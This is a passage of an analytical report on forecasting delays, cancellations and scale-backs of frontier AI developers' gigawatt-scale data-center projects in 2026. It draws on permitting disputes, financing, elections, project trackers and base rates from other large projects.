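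They missed the deadline, and on 15 May FERC opened a full review that included routes avoiding state land. Transwestern later said in sworn filings that no alternative route was workable. Source NM's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026) reported that the federal Bureau of Land Management had meanwhile approved 16 miles of the route after a 14-day review. The remaining stretch, less than two miles long and partly on state land, held up the whole pipeline.

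On 10 June, Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that first power would not arrive until 2029. Energy Transfer said in August filings that it expected the pipeline to slip to 2027, according to Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026). If SemiAnalysis is right, Epoch AI's projection of about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the campus by the end of 2028 is far too high.

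Events since June have made Oracle's date look less likely. The state Supreme Court paused the air-permit process for several weeks starting in late August. New modeling then showed pollutant concentrations about twice as high as before, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). In mid-October, Oracle proposed another redesign that would cut permitted emissions by about 35 percent. More than 4,000 people were working on the site and the data-center buildings were nearly complete, but construction of the power plant had not started.

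The developers then stopped pressing for a quick decision. The power-plant developer gave up its right to a ruling by 23 November, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Ashraf in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. In early November, the developer joined the state in asking to postpone the permit hearing due to start on 7 December. This was the first time the developers had asked for a slower timetable, according to Gentin (2026) in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*.

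Oracle also wants a connection to the local utility, El Paso Electric, for late construction work, initial testing and emergency backup. County commissioners are due to vote on the connection on 8 December. Approval might let Oracle switch on some equipment before the pipeline reaches the site, so forecasters need to specify whether "first power" includes tests on grid electricity.

The New Mexico campus counts as a delay, not a cut or a move. The October redesign left its planned computing capacity unchanged, and the nearly complete buildings give Oracle a strong reason to stay. If the state refuses the permit, Oracle could apply again or OpenAI could look for capacity elsewhere. If OpenAI did relocate, it would be hard to measure how much capacity had moved, because the company has not published a separate figure for the campus.

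Regulators' case files showed signs of trouble well before the company disclosed it. SemiAnalysis flagged a delay in March, three months before Oracle gave investors its 2027 date. Useful signs include notices that an application is incomplete, postponed hearings and, above all, an applicant giving up its own deadline. An applicant with buildings waiting for power has little reason to do that unless it fears a refusal.

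### Financing

Lenders who doubt that an AI developer will keep paying can charge more, ask for a guarantee from a richer company, or refuse to lend. Their doubts usually lead to new terms or a smaller first phase, as with NVIDIA's guarantee in Ohio, but a project that never gets a loan may be abandoned.

Lenders have been willing to finance Anthropic's $50 billion plan with Fluidstack. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces about $15.2 billion of debt for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity, and $34.5 billion for the chips. Broadcom guarantees most of the chip debt. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed portion and wanted 8.5 percent on the part without a guarantee, which is also repaid last. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Because the plan still attracted this much debt,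 Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing.

That conclusion rests on one company whose revenue then grew very quickly. OpenAI had a harder autumn, which ended with the talks over a steep interest rate for its Jalapeno site. Veja's *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI had also lowered the target for its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to at most $20 billion. OpenAI's finance chief disputed that the company had reduced its fundraising ambitions, and it has announced no capacity cut as a result.

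Lenders to the Anthropic chip deal release their money in about 16 stages as machines arrive, so trouble may appear partway through a project. Publicly traded landlords such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 disclose their borrowing and construction progress in securities filings, where a delayed loan closing or missed delivery may be the first public sign that a phase is at risk.

### Local opposition

Residents rarely decide on a data center directly, but they can pressure the councils that rezone land and approve site plans. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that builders increasingly withdraw before a formal vote, because opponents elsewhere could cite a public rejection. Builders sometimes then move the project to a friendlier county, and outsiders can't trace the move. Amazon's two Virginia withdrawals fit this pattern, though it had already bought the Loudoun land.

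Opposition to a well-funded project under construction is more likely to delay it by months than to stop it, as in New Mexico. Planning-board agendas are worth watching because repeated requests to postpone a vote often come before a withdrawal.

### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in 38 localities across ten states decided 41 measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Forty of the 41 went against the industry. Veja, citing the election site Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 restrictions and rejected 13 measures that would have made building easier.

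Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio from Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt all data-center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Amy Acton in Ohio pledged to pause construction of large data centers. OpenAI plans large campuses in both states.

The most widely quoted estimates of the capacity at risk are based on where projects are located and don't predict how many will fail. According to Veja, Goldman Sachs calculated that about 45 percent of planned growth in American capacity is in states where election results could bring new restrictions. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) gives a similar share. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate of 191 GW from the energy analytics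 firm Orennia. These totals are for planned capacity, which includes many projects that would never have gone ahead anyway.

Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, guessed on an election-night podcast that 25 to 35 percent of next year's American construction could be at risk, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper gives no calculation behind the figure.

Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate. The energy research firm expects companies to complete 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030, and only 16 percent of that 121 GW still needs approval. A Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5 percent of the 121 GW. If the pause lasted another year, it would delay more than 10 GW, but most of that capacity would still start running by the end of 2030.

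Rystad's figures also suggest that Gerstner could be right about the amount but wrong about the cause. The firm expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, whatever the new governors do.

Construction had already slowed before the elections. Developers started 8.4 GW of capacity from July to September, down 28 percent from the previous quarter, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). They then started 4.6 GW in October, the second-highest monthly figure on record. Since starts vary this much, one weak quarter in 2027 would be poor evidence that the elections had caused a slowdown.

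### What has been enacted and what was promised

New York has the only statewide pause in force. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July halts state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more, according to Linklaters (2026). Hochul's office said the pause would last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

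Texas has mostly ended a pause on data-center permits. Its environmental regulator stopped issuing them in September under Republican governor Greg Abbott and resumed in mid-November, after he had lost the election. Builders are now hurrying to get permits before his successor, Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. One of the first approvals was an air permit for a $24 billion gas-powered data center that SpaceX plans at Starbase, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. The project can't be added to xAI's list until SpaceX gives the data center's capacity and says who will use it.

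A Houston Chronicle review, quoted in Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*, found that construction had progressed at six or more of 14 projects despite the Texas pause. Some builders used permits that the state had not suspended, and others had no active permit. A stricter order from Hinojosa might work better, though a political scientist quoted by La Nación expects it to cover only new projects.

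Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, still has its own freeze on approving large new data-center connections. Its audit report is due by 10 December, and the state's utility regulator will meet on 17 December. The report and the meeting matter more to a forecaster than the campaign promises, because they could change how quickly projects get power before Hinojosa takes office.

The pauses promised in Texas, Georgia and Ohio had not taken effect by 5 December. According to KRWG's *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation* (2026), New Mexico's Senate majority leader expects bills for both a moratorium and a complete ban in the session that starts on 19 January, but has concerns about a ban. The restrictions that voters passed in November each apply only in one town or county.

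On 3 December, President Trump signed a bill that speeds up federal environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against projects, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law also requires new data centers to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand or build their own supply. Opponents will have 150 days to challenge a permitting decision in court, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The law could help projects like the New Mexico pipeline, but the state still decides on that campus's air permit.

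### The companies' promises to communities

Two days after the elections, OpenAI published commitments to the places where it builds. It promised to end non-disclosure agreements with public officials and to let residents see construction plans and the likely effects on traffic, noise and lighting, but not proprietary information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres* reports that the company had been working on the policy since August, so the elections probably affected its timing more than its content.

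Ending the confidentiality agreements could make scale-backs look more common. If the public learns about sites while OpenAI is still negotiating, it will also learn about negotiations that fail, which used to stay private. Counting only firm plans with a published size avoids most of this problem.

On 1 December, Oracle proposed bill credits for New Mexico homes and businesses served by El Paso Electric, at $55 million a year for three years and $25 million a year for another 15, or $540 million in total. KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) reports that one commissioner questioned a separate $7 million for health care, because the county couldn't monitor how for-profit clinics spent it. Opponents want the commissioners to put off the 8 December vote until next year.

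The county had approved up to $165 billion in bonds for the campus, and the credits equal about 0.3 percent of that. Oracle would presumably not offer them if it planned to leave, but they are small enough that it might offer them even if it doubted the 2027 date.

### New chip generations

A new generation of chips can need different cooling and electrical systems than a builder planned for, so a late change in chips can force a redesign and delay a site under construction. A developer that hasn't signed a lease may prefer another site that will be ready for the newer chips, as The Information reported in OpenAI's case at Abilene.

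Core Scientific, which builds data centers for the cloud company CoreWeave, fell behind schedule in Denton, Texas. It had planned to start delivering CoreWeave's sites in the first half of 2025, then told investors that changes to NVIDIA's GB200 system had forced it to redesign some of the infrastructure. It also blamed the delay on permits and, later, on weather and construction. Satellite images from late October 2025 showed several buildings without cooling units, and SemiAnalysis concluded that the company would miss its year-end target of 250 MW.

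Four reasons for the delay are on record, so people outside the company can't tell how much of it the chips caused. Revised building or mechanical permits would be good evidence of a redesign, especially if the builder filed them soon after a chip supplier changed its specifications.

### Revised demand forecasts

AI developers sign contracts for data-center capacity years before they know how much computing their customers will buy. If their sales forecasts fall, they can most easily drop options, unsigned expansions and early leases. Capacity under a take-or-pay contract is more likely to be delayed or go to another user than to be canceled.

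Microsoft's retreat in early 2025 may be the best example of a company cutting its plans because it lowered its forecast, although Microsoft never said it had done so. By April 2026 it was expanding again. A company may regret a cut within a year or so, which is a reason to check whether it later replaced the capacity. Quarterly filings help because they list purchase commitments and leases that haven't started.

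Requests to utilities are a poor guide to developers' demand. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing more than 410 GW of large connection requests in April 2026, and La Nación put the total at more than 474 GW in November, over five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the April total to be "phantom" data centers. A sharp fall in these requests would probably mean that speculators had left.

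Stricter contract terms are starting to drive out some proposed projects. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. For a 2 GW campus, the collateral could reach $3 billion. These rules should cause more projects to fail at the proposal stage and fewer after a developer has signed, so older cancellation rates may be too low for early plans and too high for contracted ones.

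### Disputes between partners

A large campus needs a landowner, a builder, a power supplier and a tenant, who often start work before agreeing on every price and date. If one leaves over a dispute, the partners who control the land and power can usually find a replacement, because a site with a power supply is valuable. Such disputes therefore normally change the partners but not the capacity. Google's Wyoming campus, for example, kept its 2.7 GW after Crusoe left.

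A site is at greater risk when its tenant leaves, particularly if nobody else wants the space. County property records and the names on permit applications can show who is still involved. A Wyoming county confirmed Google's ownership of a site in July, about four months before Google announced the project.

### How well the stated reasons hold up

Companies tend to give the explanation for a change that suits them best, and their partners or regulators may give a different one. For four changes to OpenAI's projects, other evidence adds to the public explanation or casts doubt on it.

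| Change | Public explanation | What other evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico: turbines replaced by fuel cells | Oracle cited innovation and community priorities | The turbine permits were in trouble and the turbines themselves were not secured |
| New Mexico: permit deadline waived | The state needed more time for its review | The developer wanted to avoid a refusal |
| Abilene: expansion dropped | OpenAI chose other locations | Financing terms, late power and newer chips all played a part, according to press reports |
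| Stargate UK: project paused | OpenAI cited energy costs and regulation | The site had no grid connection, and OpenAI had apparently never visited it before the announcement |

A company's stated reason for changing a plan can be true but leave out the main cause. Oracle's Julia Robin told KUNC's *Oracle revises plans for massive Project Jupiter data center to reduce emissions* (2026) that the company had changed its power plan after listening to residents. Thousands of people had commented, and the fuel cells in the new plan would emit far less pollution. But the switch also let the developers abandon two permit applications that the state had repeatedly questioned. The change is therefore better classified as a permitting problem, with local opposition as a contributing factor.

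Documents written before a plan changes are usually better evidence than statements made afterward. A regulator's letter or a sworn pipeline filing is dated, and its author had no need to justify a decision that nobody had made yet. Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence, but they are more credible when they match the documents, as Bloomberg's report about the waived deadline matches SemiAnalysis's reading of the New Mexico filings.

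None of the companies in the case tables has publicly attributed a cut, pause, move or delay to AI safety concerns, and Knuhtsen and colleagues don't list safety among their causes of delay. The nearest connection is through voters, whose worries about AI include hacking, job losses and the strain on local power and water. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new data centers in March 2026, according to McGuireWoods (2026), but it has not become law. If a moratorium stopped a campus, the developer would most likely report a permitting problem, so a forecaster would have to look at the legislators' reasons to find any link to safety.

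## Completion rates for data centers and other large projects

The strict count includes no scale-backs by the five frontier developers, but it covers less than two years, which doesn't prove that scale-backs are rare. Together the developers have 12 plans of at least 2 GW. If each plan had an independent 10 percent chance of being cut over the period, there would still be a 28 percent chance of seeing no cuts.

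Larger collections of projects give forecasters more evidence, but most include both well-funded builders and speculators. Definitions of failure also differ from one collection to another.

### Sightline Climate's tracker

The most quoted figures on late data centers in 2026 come from Sightline Climate, an energy research firm that renamed itself Currence in June. Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024. They total 190 GW and average about 245 MW each, about an eighth the size of the smallest plan that the strict count would include.

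According to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), a summary by the analyst who wrote the report, 26 percent of the capacity due in 2025 was late, and another 10 percent of projects pushed back their opening dates "without much notice." Latitude Media (2026) gives the 26 percent as a share of the 110 projects due that year, not of their capacity. If that is right, about 36 percent of the projects changed their dates. Otherwise, the two figures can't be added, because one measures capacity and the other counts projects.

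Sightline counted at least 16 GW of capacity due in 2026 across roughly 140 projects. In February, about 5 GW of that was under construction and about 11 GW showed no visible progress. Sightline forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW would not be completed in 2026.

That forecast predicts less delay than the data behind it suggest. If half of the 16 GW slipped, 8 GW would still open, including 3 GW that had shown no sign of construction in February. If only 30 percent slipped, that 3 GW would rise to about 6 GW. Yet Sightline says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Either Sightline expected some projects to be built very quickly, or it suspected that more construction was under way than it could see.

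### Why so few cancellations

Sightline had recorded nine cancellations by February, or 1.2 percent of the 777 projects. Among projects that had reached their planned opening date, the share running late was more than 20 times higher. This comparison makes cancellations look rarer than they are, because the cancellation rate also counts hundreds of projects that are not due for years.

The projects were also young. If companies announced them at an even pace from January 2024, the average one was about a year old, so the tracker implies a cancellation rate of about 1 percent a year. Companies canceled 3 percent of the projects in Uptime Institute's older group, which were proposed between 2021 and 2024. Those projects were about three years old on average by early 2026, so the annual rate was again about 1 percent. Both rates are probably underestimates, because announcements sped up over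 time, making the average project younger than these calculations assume.

Olivia Wang, the report's author, told Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. The delayed projects include some that are dead, so nine is better read as a minimum.

Sightline staff have also used the word "cancellation" loosely. In January 2026 the firm predicted at least one very public cancellation of a gigawatt-scale data center. After OpenAI dropped the extra buildings at Abilene, co-founder Mark Taylor wrote in Sightline Climate's newsletter, "I know this was an expansion, but I'm gonna count it." Taylor was scoring a prediction, so his remark doesn't show how the firm's database treats such cases. Neither count here includes the dropped expansion.

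Sightline's delay rate probably somewhat overstates the rate for frontier developers. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. But established builders can also miss deadlines. QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction after the end of 2025, when QTS had promised to finish it.

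### SemiAnalysis's objection

In their June 2026 criticism of Sightline for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen and colleagues object to more than unrealistic dates. They also argue that Sightline follows mainly large, publicly announced projects, which attract inexperienced builders and are the most likely to slip. They cite Data City, Energy Abundance's planned 5 GW campus, which was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. Satellite images show no work on the site. A project of that size would make up a noticeable share of the capacity on any list that counted it as announced.

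SemiAnalysis's main evidence is the stability of its own forecast. Over six months, it changed its estimate of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent. Its estimate for space that specialist landlords build and rent out changed by less than 5 percent.

A forecast can be stable without being accurate, and SemiAnalysis sells this one to investors. Even if it is accurate, the 1 percent figure measures how well the firm picks projects, not how often announced projects succeed. SemiAnalysis leaves doubtful projects out of its near-term totals from the start, so its forecast doesn't change when they fail.

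Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that Sightline's estimate of 5 GW under construction is far too low, since the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than that. The estimate covers only capacity due in 2026. The SemiAnalysis comparison may include buildings due later, in which case both could be right.

The most useful part of the rebuttal for a forecaster is a test of how serious a project is. SemiAnalysis considers a project past its riskiest stage once the builder has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following:

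- legal control of the land
- a defined source of power
- approved permits

A frontier developer's data-center plan can be feasible for one phase but not for another. For example, only the first 800 MW at OpenAI's Ohio campus can rely on existing grid equipment.

According to SemiAnalysis, nearly all cancelled data-center projects had no equipment on order and no agreement with a utility. Most of the projects that opponents stop are rezonings that exist only on paper. Projects involving large companies can still be delayed, and SemiAnalysis's list of real delays includes Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI.

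### Later evidence on the dispute

Data from the rest of 2026 supports SemiAnalysis on how much capacity companies are building, and Sightline on how unreliable the opening dates are.

Sightline's tracker misses a lot of construction. It counted nearly 6 GW coming online worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite-analysis firm SynMax, covers 138 projects with 9 GW, which SynMax describes as 82 percent of American capacity for 2025. That implies about 11 GW in the United States alone. At least part of the difference arises because Sightline's tracker excludes projects below 50 MW or announced before 2024. The projects in SynMax's study averaged only 65 MW.

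SemiAnalysis forecast that the United States would add 21 GW in 2026, more than the 16 GW Sightline had listed for the whole world. Construction figures from November make that forecast more plausible. Cleanview, which dates the start of a building from its foundation and steel, counted 58 GW under construction in the United States, close to the 65 GW already operating. Developers had started 38 GW of that in the previous 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before.

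The evidence on dates favors Sightline. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) cites figures from IIR Energy, which tracks industrial projects. Roughly 37 GW of American capacity was due in 2027, but land clearing had not begun for about 20 GW of it by 4 August 2026. The median project takes about 18 months from clearing to completion, so a typical site that started clearing the next day would finish in early 2028. SynMax expects 2027 completions in the low 20s of gigawatts, which would leave between a third and a half of the capacity late. Sightline had forecast nearly the same range of late capacity for 2026 using a different list of projects.

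Currence has added little to its case. On the day SemiAnalysis published its rebuttal, Currence (2026) said in a press release that roughly half of all announced American capacity would be delayed or canceled. That is a broader claim than its February forecast, which covered only capacity due in one year. Patrizio (2026) reports that Currence repeated the 30 to 50 percent forecast in July with the same figures: 777 projects, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction. The 5 GW figure was almost certainly out of date after five months of record building.

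Sightline's delay share is the better starting point for estimating the chance that an announced site opens in its announced year. A forecast built from individual sites, such as SemiAnalysis's, is safer for estimating total capacity next year. Neither figure gives the chance that a developer will abandon a 3 GW campus.

Longer-range estimates have the same limit. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) estimates announced capacity worldwide at more than 200 GW and forecasts that a little over 100 GW will open within five years. The rest includes projects that will open later or never.

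### SynMax and the Texas sites

SynMax also studied sites that OpenAI plans to use. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported the firm's finding that almost 40 percent of American data-center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), SynMax looks for milestones such as land clearing and foundations in satellite images, then checks them against permits, company statements and interviews. Projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would probably miss their dates by more than three months, according to the report.

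Oracle is to equip a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for OpenAI. The plan is for ten buildings and 1.4 GW, with delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots and visible construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. If the buildings are about equal in size, one would account for 140 MW. At the 1.2 GW site in Milam County, also in Texas, SynMax could see only one building under construction.

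The companies denied any delays. OpenAI said its construction was on schedule and would speed up. Oracle said every data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time," and SB Energy made a similar statement about the Milam County project.

These denials are hard to test because the companies have published few dates for individual buildings. OpenAI's 18-month target for SoftBank's two sites, which include Milam, ends in March 2027, so a campus could have one building under way in April 2026 and still be on its builder's internal schedule. But completing 1.2 GW in the remaining 11 months would be much faster than SynMax's 18-month median, which is based mostly on far smaller projects.

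Construction executives told the Financial Times that the sites were short of electricians and pipe fitters. More money can't fix that shortage quickly, which makes SynMax's account more plausible than the denials. The images show no sign that OpenAI or Oracle has reduced either site, so if SynMax is right, both sites are delayed and belong in neither count.

SynMax tested its own forecasts, and the results favor its product. The test covered its September 2025 forecasts for 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that IIR Energy had listed as due by the end of June 2026. Where the reported opening date was earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate, 99 percent of the capacity failed to open on time. The test gives good reason to distrust a date that the state of the site makes physically implausible, but it is weaker evidence for SynMax's forecasts in less obvious cases. About 69 percent of capacity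 fell on the expected side of SynMax's median date, whereas a well-calibrated median should split the outcomes evenly.

Projects' chances of completion appear to improve most when they break ground. Business Report notes that projects under construction are more likely to finish because their builders have already secured labor, equipment and financing. According to SynMax's construction study, projects that break ground also take about five months less to build than they used to.

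### Projects that meet local opposition

Three groups publish counts of data-center projects that met local resistance: Data Center Watch, a nationwide research project; Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap; and the firm Relae. Their totals for the same three months can differ by a factor of two.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What it counts |
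|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | None given | About $130 billion | Canceled after sustained local opposition |
| Relae | July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped because of community pushback |

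Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that disruptions in the first quarter roughly matched those in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the total then fell by almost half in the spring. Data Center Watch counts delays together with outright blocks, so a project held up for three months by a planning board counts the same as one that is cancelled. The total therefore overstates the number of scale-backs by an unknown amount.

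Relae's figures are easier to interpret because it explains how each project ended. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Since a refused company can apply again, only the five withdrawals resemble the events in the strict and broad counts.

Cancellations are rising, however. Relae had counted seven in the same quarter of 2025. Sixteen cancellations a quarter would be about 6 percent a year of the more than 1,000 announced projects that Currence now tracks. This is only a rough estimate because the two firms use different lists of projects, but it is well above the 1 percent a year in Sightline's February data.

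These projects are much smaller than the ones that frontier developers announce. Data Center Watch's 75 projects average $1.7 billion, and Relae's 16 average $4 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, $4 billion would pay for about a third of a gigawatt. If the stated investment includes chips, the projects' capacity is even smaller. A 2 GW campus would usually bring a county far more tax revenue than these projects, and would probably draw more opponents.

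Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's finding that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were eventually canceled. This rate does not apply to every site with protesters, because Heatmap Pro's figures concern sustained opposition and most contested projects are still at the proposal stage. One half is a reasonable starting estimate for a frontier developer's unbuilt site that still needs rezoning, but it is far too high for Oracle's New Mexico campus, where the buildings are nearly complete.

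Heatmap Pro believes its dollar totals are too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. It also leaves out some projects that the Texas and New York pauses stalled.

### Requests for grid power

Utility queues contain the largest figures in this debate but are the least relevant to frontier developers, because requests cost little to file and a company can submit several for the same data center.

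In Texas, removing the requests that SemiAnalysis considers phantom leaves about 99 GW of the April 2026 queue, or 24 percent. Similar shares appear elsewhere when utilities ask for firmer commitments:

| Group of requests | Starting total | Remaining | Share | How a project qualifies as remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid queue, April 2026 | 410 GW | 99 GW | 24% | SemiAnalysis considers it real |
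| AEP Ohio | 30 GW | 5.6 GW | 19% | The customer accepts stricter contract terms |
| United States, August 2026 | About 783 GW | 183 GW | 23% | It has a construction or supply agreement with a utility |

The national total is the 183 GW that Business Report says had signed agreements, plus roughly 600 GW of proposed projects still looking for power. The signed share, 23 percent, could rise if some of those projects sign agreements later.

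These shares are not completion rates, because a project can pass every test in the table and still fail, and a serious company can drop a duplicate request without reducing its plans. Robb (2026) reports in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* that companies canceled 6 GW of large power requests in Georgia in the three months to September 2025. Robb adds that for every project that failed there or elsewhere, another two even larger ones seemed to appear.

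Texas now asks for proof of site control and a study fee of at least $100,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that speculative filings slowed after the change. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of a 2 GW campus, so it would not deter a frontier developer. An announced plan with a named developer has usually passed the screening that removes most queue entries, so applying a 76 or 81 percent failure rate to Meta's Hyperion would be a serious mistake.

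SynMax has written that between 25 and 65 percent of proposed data-center projects will never be developed, but does not explain how it derived that range. The range is consistent with most of the evidence but too wide to help much with a forecast.

### Power plants that asked to connect

Unlike data centers, power plants include a group of large projects old enough for most to have succeeded or failed. According to the 2024 edition of *Queued Up*, a report by the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 19 percent of the power plants that applied to join the American grid between 2000 and 2018 were operating by the end of 2023. Those plants made up only 14 percent of the capacity that had applied, so large plants were less likely to be completed than small ones.

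The rate is low because applying costs developers little. Companies that build power plants often submit several applications to find out where connecting to the grid would cost least, then drop the rest. Frontier AI developers do similar screening privately. OpenAI, for example, reviewed more than 300 proposals before naming five sites. The laboratory's rate therefore understates the odds that a site chosen this way will be completed.

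The long observation period has the opposite effect. Every plant in the group had at least five years to succeed or fail, while most projects in a data-center tracker that began in 2024 haven't had time to fail.

Plants close to completion have a very different record from projects in the queue data. Antonio and Hodge, of the US Energy Information Administration, examined 32 GW of solar capacity that developers planned to open between October 2025 and September 2026. About 5 GW, or 16 percent, had been delayed from an earlier date. Many of the delayed projects were in late construction or testing, and those delays typically lasted a month or two. This difference supports sorting AI data-center plans by stage of development before choosing a base rate.

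Canceled power plants can also hurt data centers that need their electricity. Cleanview's *America is Losing Power Projects When It Needs Them Most* analyzed 1,891 American power projects canceled in 2025, 93 percent of them clean energy. Virginia, the largest data-center market, lost 6.7 GW of potential generation. The federal administration's policies caused many of the cancellations, so they are a poor base rate for data centers, which the same administration has tried to speed up.

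### Megaprojects

The researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled a database of more than 16,000 large projects, from railways and dams to Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 47.9 percent finished on or under budget. Only 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent met both and delivered the expected benefits.

These figures are too pessimistic as a guide to scale-backs, because a project can fail the test by costing slightly more than planned or opening a little late, even if its capacity is never cut. The 8.5 percent also doesn't measure how many builders gave up, since only finished projects have a final cost.

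Cost overruns varied widely by type of project, averaging 1 percent for solar farms and 120 percent for nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the gap to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so crews get faster as they go, and a problem in one row doesn't stop work on the others. A nuclear plant is close to a single custom-made object that earns nothing until it is complete.

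A gigawatt-scale campus can combine repeated and one-off parts. Its computer halls repeat, and the developer can use the first while crews build the eighth, which is how Abilene opened. Its private power plant or pipeline may be a one-off that every hall depends on. For Hyperion or the Ohio campus, a forecaster should therefore expect the late phases to be riskier than the early ones, and a partial build to be more likely than total abandonment.

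### Green hydrogen

Green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, attracted a rush of gigawatt-scale announcements within a few years, as AI data centers did. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects over three years and found that only 7 percent of the capacity announced for 2023 opened on schedule.

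Announced totals can be a poor guide to what gets built, even when governments support an industry. But hydrogen's 7 percent is an on-time rate, and some of the other 93 percent may still open. The comparable data-center figure is Sightline's 26 percent for late capacity, not its nine cancellations. By that measure, hydrogen did several times worse than data centers.

The main reason is the lack of buyers. Green hydrogen costs more than hydrogen from natural gas, and many producers announced plants before any customer had agreed to pay the difference. Frontier developers, by contrast, plan data centers for their own use, and in 2026 the large ones wanted more computing than they could get. When OpenAI gave up the extra land at Abilene, Microsoft took it within weeks.

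The hydrogen rate is already relevant to plans without a committed user, such as Stargate UK. It would become more relevant if demand for computing weakened, because more of the announced capacity would lack committed users.

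## Estimating how often scale-backs happen

The five frontier developers have 12 announced plans of at least 2 GW, and by 5 December 2026 none had been scaled back under the strict definition. A forecast for 2027 can start with a rate that allows for how short this record is, then adjust it for what else is known. Using a rate of zero would treat a strict scale-back as impossible. Completion rates from outside projects can't replace the record, since most of those projects are smaller and have weaker owners.

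### What the record gives

The table uses the developers' case tables unchanged. The last two rows add OpenAI's two arguable cases, which are the dropped expansion at Abilene and NVIDIA's smaller investment.

| Count | Events | Per plan | Per developer-year | Per gigawatt announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0 of 12 | 0 in 9.6 | 0 of about 54 GW |
| Broad | 0 | 0 of 17 | 0 in 9.6 | 0 of about 60 GW |
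| Broad, with Abilene | 1 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0.10 | 0.6 of about 60 GW (1%) |
| Broad, with Abilene and NVIDIA | 2 | 2 of 17 (12%) | 0.21 | Unknown |

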